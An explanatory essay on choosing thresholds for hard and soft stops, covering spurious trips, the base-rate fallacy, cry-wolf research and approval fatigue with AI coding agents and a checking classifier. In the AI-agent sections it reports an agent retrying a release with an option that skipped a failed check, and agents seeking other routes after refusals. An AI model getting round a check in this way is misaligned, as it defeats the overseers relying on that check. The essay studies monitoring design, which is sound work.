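# Setting alert thresholds for AI monitoring systems so that hard stops stay credible

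## What a hard stop is and how it loses credibility

An AI monitoring system uses data about a process, a machine, a patient or another AI system to estimate whether something dangerous is happening. Some monitors only raise a warning. Others can halt what they monitor, for example by cutting power to a conveyor, refusing a prescription or blocking a command on a computer. The designer must choose a threshold, the score or probability at which the monitor warns or halts the activity. Lowering the threshold catches more real hazards but also interrupts more harmless work.

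That trade-off depends on how people react to the monitor as well as on statistics. Workers whose machine keeps halting for no reason find ways to keep it running, and a monitor they have switched off catches nothing. Process engineers, railway companies, hospitals and computer-security teams dealt with this problem long before AI monitors existed, so much of the evidence comes from automatic stops without AI. This evidence applies to AI monitors to the extent that the person in front of the stopped machine is in the same position, which seems likely for most purposes, although the exact numbers may not carry over.

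### Hard stops and soft stops

A hard stop halts an operation or blocks an action until a set condition is met or an authorised person releases it. A soft stop interrupts with a warning that the recipient can dismiss.

The storage tank is the usual factory example. Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, describe its high-level trip, which stops a pump and closes a series of valves when the liquid reaches a preset level, without anyone having to act. A tank may also have a soft stop, an alarm set somewhat lower that sounds in the control room and that the operator can acknowledge without doing anything further.

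Hospitals build both hard and soft stops into the software doctors use to order drugs. According to the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, whereas a hard stop prevents the order or allows it only after a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a trial of a hard stop that blocked doctors from ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a pair that can cause severe bleeding. A soft stop would show the same caution in a pop-up with an "OK" button.

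An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions of its own, such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code, a programming agent from the company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve or refuse a command before running it. This prompt is a soft stop, even though the agent can't continue until the user responds, because the person who gets the warning can also approve the command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a second model checks the commands instead. Anthropic designed that model never to approve certain commands, such as sending secrets to an outside address, and calls these "hard denies". A user who wants such a command to run has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

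An AI monitor may watch people, plant or patients and halt a machine or an order. In other systems, an AI agent is what gets halted, and the monitor is other software, often a second AI model. Both arrangements need a threshold, but false stops affect different parties. A packer whose line halts gets annoyed and remembers it, while an agent that is refused tries something else, sometimes a way around the stop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log, in which a check failed before a software release and the agent tried the release again with an option that skipped the check. The people responsible for the agent still decide whether its monitor stays on.

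### How a stop loses credibility

A warning works only if a person acts on it. It loses credibility when people ignore it or respond late, as they tend to after many false warnings. A hard stop, such as a valve that shuts automatically, takes effect whether or not the operator believes the sensor that triggered it.

A false stop, meaning a hard stop when no hazard was present, can do more harm than a little lost production. Process engineers call it a spurious trip. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 counts it as a safe failure, but gives reasons to doubt that label. Spurious trips may reduce people's confidence in the safety system, the restart afterwards has hazards of its own, and some stops are dangerous in themselves, like an airbag that inflates while the car is moving. People who lose confidence in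 a stop bypass it, restart without investigating, weaken its settings, or have it removed.

To bypass a monitor is to switch it off or route around it, so that later alerts have no effect. An override is a decision to proceed against one particular alert. Vaudrey and de Salis, writing as safety consultants, say that operators end up bypassing safety functions that trip spuriously too often. They give explosion suppressors as a fairly typical example but offer no count. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives figures from a survey that Germany's statutory accident insurers ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, and on 10% permanently. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of it. The percentages are rough because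 they are estimates from people the insurers reached through trade fairs, journals and social media.

The survey also suggests that people can come to defeat a stop that has never fired falsely, because it blocks work they have to do. Respondents most often connected defeating with fault-finding and fault clearance (63.3%), then with setting up and repair, jobs in which a worker may need to see the machine move while the guard prevents it. People seem to defeat devices less often when the devices hinder work less. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, which are more like a safety camera.

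People sometimes turn an override into a bypass without quite intending to. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that, after an automatic brake application on one train, the driver and fireman did not stop and call the signaller as they should have. They cancelled the braking after the train had slowed by only about 8 mph, in a way that also made later brake demands ineffective. The train then ran towards a red signal, and the protection equipment could no longer control its speed.

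Users of AI agents bypass monitors on a larger scale. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and 25% of interactive sessions start in the prompt-skipping mode. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts, but they are measured from usage data.

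If an operator restarts a system without checking why it stopped, the monitor still works but the detection is wasted. In June 2020 a train passed a red signal near Chalfont & Latimer station, outside London, and a safety device applied its emergency brake. The driver needed the signaller's authority to go on, but reset the device without asking and continued towards a platform where another train was standing (RAIB, 2021). The trains did not collide. British railways call this "reset and continue". A strategy paper published by the rail regulator, ORR, reports 41 cases up to the end of 2014, out of 929 occasions (4.4%) when the national train-stop system had halted a train that had passed a red signal.

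All 929 of those stops had a real cause, so drivers sometimes restart without looking even after a true stop. The count doesn't show how many false stops they had experienced before. One reason for restarting is that a true stop looks false to a driver who believes the signal is green. *Signal passed at danger, Purley* (RAIB, 2007) describes a freight driver who mistook the green signal on the neighbouring line for his own and reset the system as soon as it halted his train. In the strategy paper, planners rejected a stricter setting for trains with weak brakes, partly because drivers would meet more stops and could "lose faith in the system", which might lead to more resets. They did not test this prediction.

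Engineers can also leave a stop in place but make it fire less often. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. The lost second may not have decided the outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that when the system recognised an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid it within the limits set for its braking. Hard braking might have made the impact less severe, but the design ruled out emergency braking for that purpose alone and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down until about a second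 before the crash.

The most complete loss of credibility is removal, which can happen even to a hard stop that works. The warfarin block was much better than a milder warning at preventing the dangerous drug combination. PSNet reports that the investigators still ended the trial and abandoned the block because several patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. Those few harmful delays were enough, even without a long history of nuisance stops.

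### Why an accurate monitor can still be wrong most of the time

The threshold controls false stops, which are one of the things that turn people against a monitor. A designer should expect more of them than the quoted accuracy suggests. To see why, suppose an AI camera watches the area around a packaging line and can stop the line when somebody is in danger, such as when a hand is close to the moving parts. In a week it judges 1,000 situations, only one of which is dangerous.

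The base rate is the share of situations judged in which the hazard is present, here 1 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless situations that it flags. Predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, which for workers on the line is the chance that a given stop was for a real hazard. The camera can be set to a loose threshold, which stops the line at a low score, or a strict one, which requires a higher score.

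| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| True stops a week | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 |
| False stops a week | 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 | 999 × 0.002 = 1.998 |
| Predictive value | 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) = 4.5% | 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 1.998) = 29% |
| Dangerous situations missed a year | 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 | 52 × 0.20 = 10.4 |

The loose setting causes about 20 false stops of the line a week, and roughly one stop in 22 is real. The strict setting reduces false stops to about two a week, and two stops in seven are real. But as the last row shows, the strict setting misses about ten dangerous situations a year, compared with between two and three on the loose setting.

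Most people who hear that a monitor catches 95% of hazards and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless situations would guess that a stop is probably justified. The mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and it consists in leaving out how rare the hazard is. Two per cent is a small share, but it is a small share of 999. In general:

predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

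When the base rate is tiny, the predictive value depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity at the loose setting would raise the predictive value only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value, with sensitivity still at 95%, would raise it to 32%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the point to intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,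 about 2% would be true, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. The arithmetic is sound given his assumed numbers, but he did not test his belief about how people would react. The skew has lasted. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large security operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

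A false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a single judgement. If the packaging camera judged the scene once a second through a 40-hour week, it would make 144,000 judgements, and the strict setting's 0.2% would produce about 288 false stops instead of two.

False blocks add up in the same way when an AI agent works on a long task. Anthropic tested its checking model on 10,000 real actions and found a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The model's sensitivity was 83%, measured on a very small sample of 52 actions that really had gone beyond what the user wanted. If an agent takes 500 checked actions in a task and the errors are independent, it meets two false blocks on average. Only about 13% of such tasks finish without one, so ending the session at every block would cut most of them short. Anthropic instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds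 another route. The software halts the agent and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

Moving a single threshold trades false alarms against missed hazards, and the better setting depends on how much harm each error does. The inputs to the decision to stop are confidence, severity and corroboration. Confidence is the probability, on the evidence so far, that the hazard is present. Severity is how bad the harm would be, including whether anyone could undo it. Corroboration is agreement from a second sensor, model or person, or from a reading at another time, before the system acts.

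## How repeated false alarms change the way people respond

To choose between the loose and strict settings of the packaging camera, a designer needs some idea of how the packers will respond after ten or fifty false stops. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for a tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms, including true ones, after repeated false ones. Laboratory experiments produce the effect reliably, but its size depends on whether people can check an alarm, how busy they are and how each kind of mistake affects them. The evidence from workplaces is more mixed.

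Nearly all of this research concerns warnings. With a hard stop, people respond after the system has halted, either by looking for the cause or by just pressing restart. People who have learned to ignore warnings would probably also restart without looking for the cause, but the experiments did not test restarts.

### Compliance and reliance

People can trust a monitor through compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and through reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. A packer complies by searching the line for a trapped hand after a stop, and relies on the camera by reaching past the moving parts without much care, assuming the camera would have stopped the line if there were any danger.

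Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming there is no hazard when it is silent) might be separate dimensions of trust. The simple prediction is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Compliance should then follow the alarm's predictive value, and reliance its negative predictive value, which is the share of silent periods with no hazard.

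At the strict setting, only 29% of the packaging camera's stops are correct, compared with 99.98% of its silences. The packers will therefore have many reasons to doubt the stops and almost none to doubt the silence. If they behave as predicted, they will no longer be keeping watch themselves when the camera misses a situation, which happens about ten times a year at this setting.

Experiments support the prediction only in part. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan doctoral dissertation, reviews several. In a 2006 study by Dixon and Wickens, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an imperfect aid watched the gauges for failures. Some had an aid that added five false alarms to ten real failures, and others had one that missed five. Participants whose aid gave false alarms monitored the gauges worse, while those whose aid missed failures did worse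 on the other tasks, presumably because they had to watch the gauges themselves. But a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, using aids that were right 60% of the time, found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. People whose aid was prone to false alarms also did worse at their tracking task than people with no aid.

False alarms are not the worse error in every setting. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a warning system for air traffic conflicts. By Schuler's account, the pilots did better when the system made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, points out that most studies in which false alarms did more harm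 used difficult detection tasks. In one study where both kinds of error were easy to see, false alarms and misses did similar damage to trust.

A designer can use the simple prediction as a first estimate and allow for some spillover, because a packer who is fed up with false stops may come to think the camera doesn't work at all.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

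Probability matching, the habit of answering alarms about as often as they are true, is an odd strategy. When a quarter of the alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75).

A person who matches also answers only a quarter of the true alarms, which affects the choice of threshold. Suppose the packaging camera could only warn, and the packers responded to its warnings at a rate exactly equal to its predictive value.

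| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that set off a warning | 95% | 80% |
| Warnings that packers act on | 4.5% | 29% |
| Hazards that get a response | 0.95 × 0.045 = 4.3% | 0.80 × 0.29 = 23% |
| Hazards that get a response, out of 52 a year | about 2 | about 12 |

Packers would respond in about five times as many dangerous situations with the lower-sensitivity setting. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a predictive value of 4.5% is far below anything Bliss and colleagues tested, and packers can often see for themselves whether a hand is in the way. Still, the calculation shows why a designer can't judge a warning by the monitor's sensitivity alone.

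Even when people respond to an alarm, they may respond late. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues varied a warning's predictive value, the share of warnings that were true, while participants did a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for quick responses to the warnings. Responses were fast when the predictive value was high and mostly slow when it was low. In between, they split into a fast group and a slow group. People still responded quickly when only 39% of warnings were true, but slowed down at 25%.

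The participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the payments on offer. The slow responders kept tracking until they had a good reason to stop, which is what the experiment paid them to do. This makes the cry-wolf effect hard to explain as carelessness.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examined the effect in more detail in four experiments with 256 participants. Students ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. They did sums to order supplies while a monitor flagged containers it classed as faulty, and they decided whether to send each container back. In every condition, the monitor caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the sound ones. The experimenters varied only how common faulty containers were, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the predictive value (the share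 of flagged containers that were faulty) from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check whether an alarm was true. They practised with feedback, and then the experimenters told them exactly how often the monitor was right. By the second half of the session, participants acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on almost all when 70% or 90% were true.

At the low end, people responded to alarms in very different ways, although their averages look like probability matching. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten. Another 16 answered some and skipped others, generally answering more than strict matching would imply. The remaining three answered practically everything. A designer who plans for the average packer may therefore be planning for behavior that no actual packer shows. Responses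 may also differ between shifts, with one obeying every stop and the next ignoring them.

Payments again explain part of the pattern. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so acting on an alarm raised the expected score only if the alarm was more likely than not to be true. People who ignored the alarms also had more time for their sums, and on average participants completed more orders in the conditions with poor alarms. The cry-wolf effect started at a predictive value of about 50% in this experiment and somewhere between 25% and 39% in Getty's. There is probably no single figure below which people stop responding, because it depends on how much they lose by answering a false alarm. A packer with an output target may be much less patient than a student in a laboratory.

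Schuler pooled the results of experiments in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. Blind compliance, meaning acting on an alarm without checking it, rose with predictive value (regression coefficient 0.74). If that is an ordinary slope, compliance rises by about seven percentage points for each ten-point rise in predictive value. The corresponding coefficient for reliance was 0.89. Much of this literature consists of experiments with students and frequent hazards, so the direction of the relationship is more certain than the slope.

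An earlier synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, which Schuler also describes, covered 35 data points from 20 studies. It found that aids that were correct less than about 70% of the time left people worse off than working without help. The packaging camera is well above that level, since it is right about 98% of the time even at the loose setting. But the packers notice its stops, and few of those are true alarms, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to their compliance.

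First impressions may also be hard to undo. Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified vessels using an aid whose reliability changed partway through, between 55% and 95%. People slowly came to use the aid more when it got better, and their use of it fell further when it got worse. A team that launches a monitor at a loose setting and tightens it after complaints may therefore have to wait a while before the packers take it seriously again.

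### Letting people check the alarm

In Manzey's first experiment, people had to guess whether an alarm was true. In the other three, they could check the raw data to find out for certain, though this took time away from their other work.

| Experiment | Participants | Means of checking | Response when only 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Acted on about 16% of alarms and ignored the rest |
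| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds with the raw data | Checked almost every alarm |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds with the raw data | Mostly checked; 1 person in 12 ignored more than 80% |
| 4 | 60 | Raw data, but with a third task to do | Ignored most alarms; 3 people in 12 ignored more than 90% |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, even though nine out of ten alarms were still false. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference. Extra work brought the effect back, but only when the share of true alarms was lowest. When 30% of alarms were true, even the busiest participants checked more often than they did anything else.

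In a study by Manzey and colleagues, people checked alarms that were 90% likely to be false but often acted without checking on alarms that were 90% likely to be true. The chance of a mistake and the penalty for it were the same in both cases. The researchers had expected people to check mainly when they were unsure, with alarms that were true about half the time. People seem to mind missing a real fault more than reacting to a false alarm, or perhaps they just prefer doing something to doing nothing. The setting may have encouraged this, since the participants were playing chemical plant operators.

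All this checking led people to make better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. In the second experiment, they handled 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, and 82% when 70% were true. But checking took time, and when half the alarms or fewer were true, people completed about 61 supply orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where they couldn't check.

Misses had a sharper effect once checking was possible. When the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, participants went from checking none of the silences to checking about 40% of them. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, they checked only about 9%. On the packaging line, where more than 99.9% of silences are correct and everyone is busy, hardly anyone is likely to double-check a silent camera.

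A computer security experiment shows the same trade-off between time and accuracy. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had volunteers act as junior analysts. Most were recruited through computing mailing lists and security courses. Each alarm reported that somebody had logged in from two distant cities in less time than it would take to travel between them. The volunteers had to decide whether to pass it to a senior colleague, using a guide that explained how to recognise innocent causes. Half of the 50 alarms were false for 25 of the volunteers, while 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for another 26.

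Both groups caught a similar share of the real attacks, with medians of 83% and 86%. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms it escalated were real attacks, compared with 80% in the other group.

Most of that last difference comes from the mix of alarms each group received, although Layman and Roden treat it as a loss of precision caused by the false alarms. The first group's figures imply that they wrongly passed on about 21% of the false alarms. If the second group had judged each alarm equally well, only about 39% of the alarms they passed on would have been real, because 43 of their 50 alarms were false. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The extra time the volunteers spent on each alarm is better evidence that false alarms changed how they worked, but the session lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether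 analysts would keep up the effort for months.

These experiments suggest giving the person at the machine a quick way to see why a hard stop happened. On the packaging line, this could be the camera's image, displayed next to the restart button. The packers would have to be able to read it in seconds, and they would need to be given that time.

Manzey and colleagues see no real need for a human to decide how to respond when nobody can check an alarm and more than half of the alarms are true, because people will obey nearly every alarm anyway. If fewer than half are true and a miss would be disastrous, they recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, like those airlines give pilots for collision warnings. An automatic stop is a stricter version of such an order, and it does not remove the disruption that false alarms cause.

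### Hospital wards

Hospitals are the best place to study the cry-wolf effect, since alarms there sound constantly and rarely require a response. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital over 40 sessions. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. On the ward, 1% of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable.

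The researchers measured how long a nurse outside the room took to enter it after a potentially serious alarm, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours (ward) | Modelled response time | Observed median | Time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
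| 30–79 | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled response time doubles from the first row to the last, and this is the result people usually cite from the study. The observed medians don't rise steadily, and the shortest is in the group with the most alarms. The change was in the slowest responses. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of later alarms waited almost an hour for a response. Designers should worry about such long delays, but they are different from a general slowdown, and the last row is based on only 58 alarms.

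The study also does not show that the useless alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. For example, an infant who keeps kicking a sensor loose sets off many alarms, and a nurse who knows the cause may respond to them slowly. The text message sent with most alarms also gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses had to walk to the room to check.

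A larger study from the same hospital does not clearly support the association. *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017) covered 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 (about 0.4%) were actionable. This time the researchers could adjust for differences between nurses, patients and alarms.

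Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, lists the main factors associated with faster responses, and a low number of recent useless alarms is not among them. Nurses responded faster when they had less than a year's experience, when they had only one patient, and when no family member was at the bedside. They responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms and slowed slightly with each hour of the shift. The typical response took about ten minutes, but nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital infers from this that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. That is plausible, though 50 actionable alarms is a small sample.

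The study doesn't show why experienced nurses responded more slowly than new ones. They could have alarm fatigue that builds up over years, which a two-hour window would not detect, or they could have learned which alarms can wait.

Staff in Swedish emergency departments sort alarms in a similar way. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The median rose by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour when severity was low, and for every 128 when it was high. Busy staff seem to have let the less important alarms wait and kept answering the urgent ones. They could do so because the monitor labelled alarms by severity. If a camera stops a packing line in the same way for a hand and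 for a loose glove, the packers can't tell from the stop which one is urgent.

Repetition may matter more than the total number of alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders and drug warnings in their patients' electronic records. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Their likelihood of accepting one fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The researchers found no decline over time in acceptance of newly introduced reminders.

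That last result is evidence against the idea that alerts simply wear people out. The clinicians seem to have reacted to getting too many messages at once and to messages that contained nothing new. A designer can reduce both. If the packaging camera stops the line four times in a morning because of the same reflection, the fourth stop probably damages the system's credibility more than a stop with a new cause would.

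### Air traffic control and tornado warnings

Air traffic controllers get an automatic conflict alert when two aircraft are heading too close to each other. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. If false alarms always made people indifferent to alerts, these controllers should be indifferent to theirs.

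In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar data on 497 conflict alerts from five facilities to examine whether false alerts led controllers to miss true ones or respond to them late. They classified 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

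Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result fits the laboratory findings quite well. Controllers always have the aircraft on radar and can check an alert at a glance, as people could in Manzey's later experiments. More than half of the alerts were true, and at that level most laboratory participants still responded to most alarms. Controllers also have a strong reason to check, because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. A packaging line has few of these advantages. The packer isn't watching for the hazard, and most stops are false even at the strict setting.

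Tornado warnings resemble AI monitoring alerts in that most are false and the people who receive them have other things to do. Studies disagree about the effect of false warnings, but two found evidence of harm. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), surveyed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

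Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the local record.

None of the three studies settles the matter, because the surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they did and the casualty study has no direct data on behaviour. But the last finding suggests that people have to notice an alarm was false before it can change their behaviour, and the laboratory experiments assume that they do notice. Someone who hears a siren and sees no tornado may suppose that one passed a few miles away. A packer standing beside a machine when it stops for no reason will know at once that the alarm was false, so in this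 respect the laboratory experiments are probably the better guide to a packaging line.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many useless ones. The term is common in the medical literature, but researchers rarely measure the fatigue itself. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and other prescribers. Only one review gave a rule for identifying fatigue from data, and that rule used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many of the overrides were appropriate.

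A high override rate does not prove fatigue, because people may be right to override the alerts. If the packaging camera gave a dismissible warning at its loose setting, a packer who judged every warning correctly would dismiss more than 95% of them. A low override rate isn't reassuring if people accept whatever the screen suggests. Similarly, a user who approves nearly every prompt from an AI agent may have read all of them or none. A failure to respond is also hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study of American control facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief.

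If people override alerts for reasons other than fatigue, showing fewer alerts may not help. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of medication alerts in which drug interaction warnings were the type doctors most often overrode inappropriately, though not the type they overrode most often overall. They argue that fatigue should make people override every type at a similar rate. The doctors may instead have misjudged how serious interactions are, or the warnings may have explained the danger badly. In either case, showing fewer interaction warnings would do little good and could let dangerous combinations through. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a doctor with alert fatigue might still make exceptions for alerts that look important.

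They propose measuring how often people respond appropriately at the start, then looking for a statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline, after allowing for other causes such as seasonal workload. Nobody has yet validated this measure. It also requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate, which in a hospital means reviewing individual cases.

This judgement is easier with a hard stop, because looking before restarting is the appropriate response to every stop, true or false. The designer can count how often packers do it, but has to measure the baseline early. In Manzey's worst condition, participants had met only about 40 alarms in practice, and had seen the monitor's true figures, before they began ignoring most alarms. The packers would reach 40 stops in about two weeks at the loose setting and about fourteen weeks at the strict one. If a team starts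 counting after three months at the loose setting, it could mistake the habits of packers who have already stopped trusting the camera for normal behaviour.

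## How people respond when an AI agent asks for approval

A permission prompt is more like the moment after a hard stop than an ordinary alarm is, because the AI agent is already waiting and a person decides whether it may go on, as a packer decides whether to press restart. In several studies from 2026, researchers planted actions that people should have refused and counted how many of these people caught.

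Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It is a form of alert fatigue in which the tired person actively lets an action go ahead, rather than ignoring an alarm.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

In the largest of these studies, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested its classifier, the AI model that checks commands in Claude Code's newer mode, on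 the same commands.

Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements between testers and classifier. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Using the testers as a backup to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because they refused just 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

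People also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue within sessions explains only roughly 36 of the 910 wrong approvals. If the testers had caught 17% throughout, they would still have approved about 874 dangerous commands. Some testers may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, which would be a slower form of fatigue. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

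The decline is also uncertain. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized session lengths or the position of the dangerous prompt, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start.

The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to be careful, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the product that contains the classifier. The study counted only responses to dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%; the false-positive rate of 0.4% comes from a separate Anthropic test. These problems seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but the exact figures may not apply to developers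 working on their own code.

The blogger Simon Willison accepted the main finding the day after Anthropic published it, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that its agents now resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing, and an AI model graded the harm.

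Even so, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the results if the user is studying one important change, because the experiment instead tested a single bad command in a stream of routine ones.

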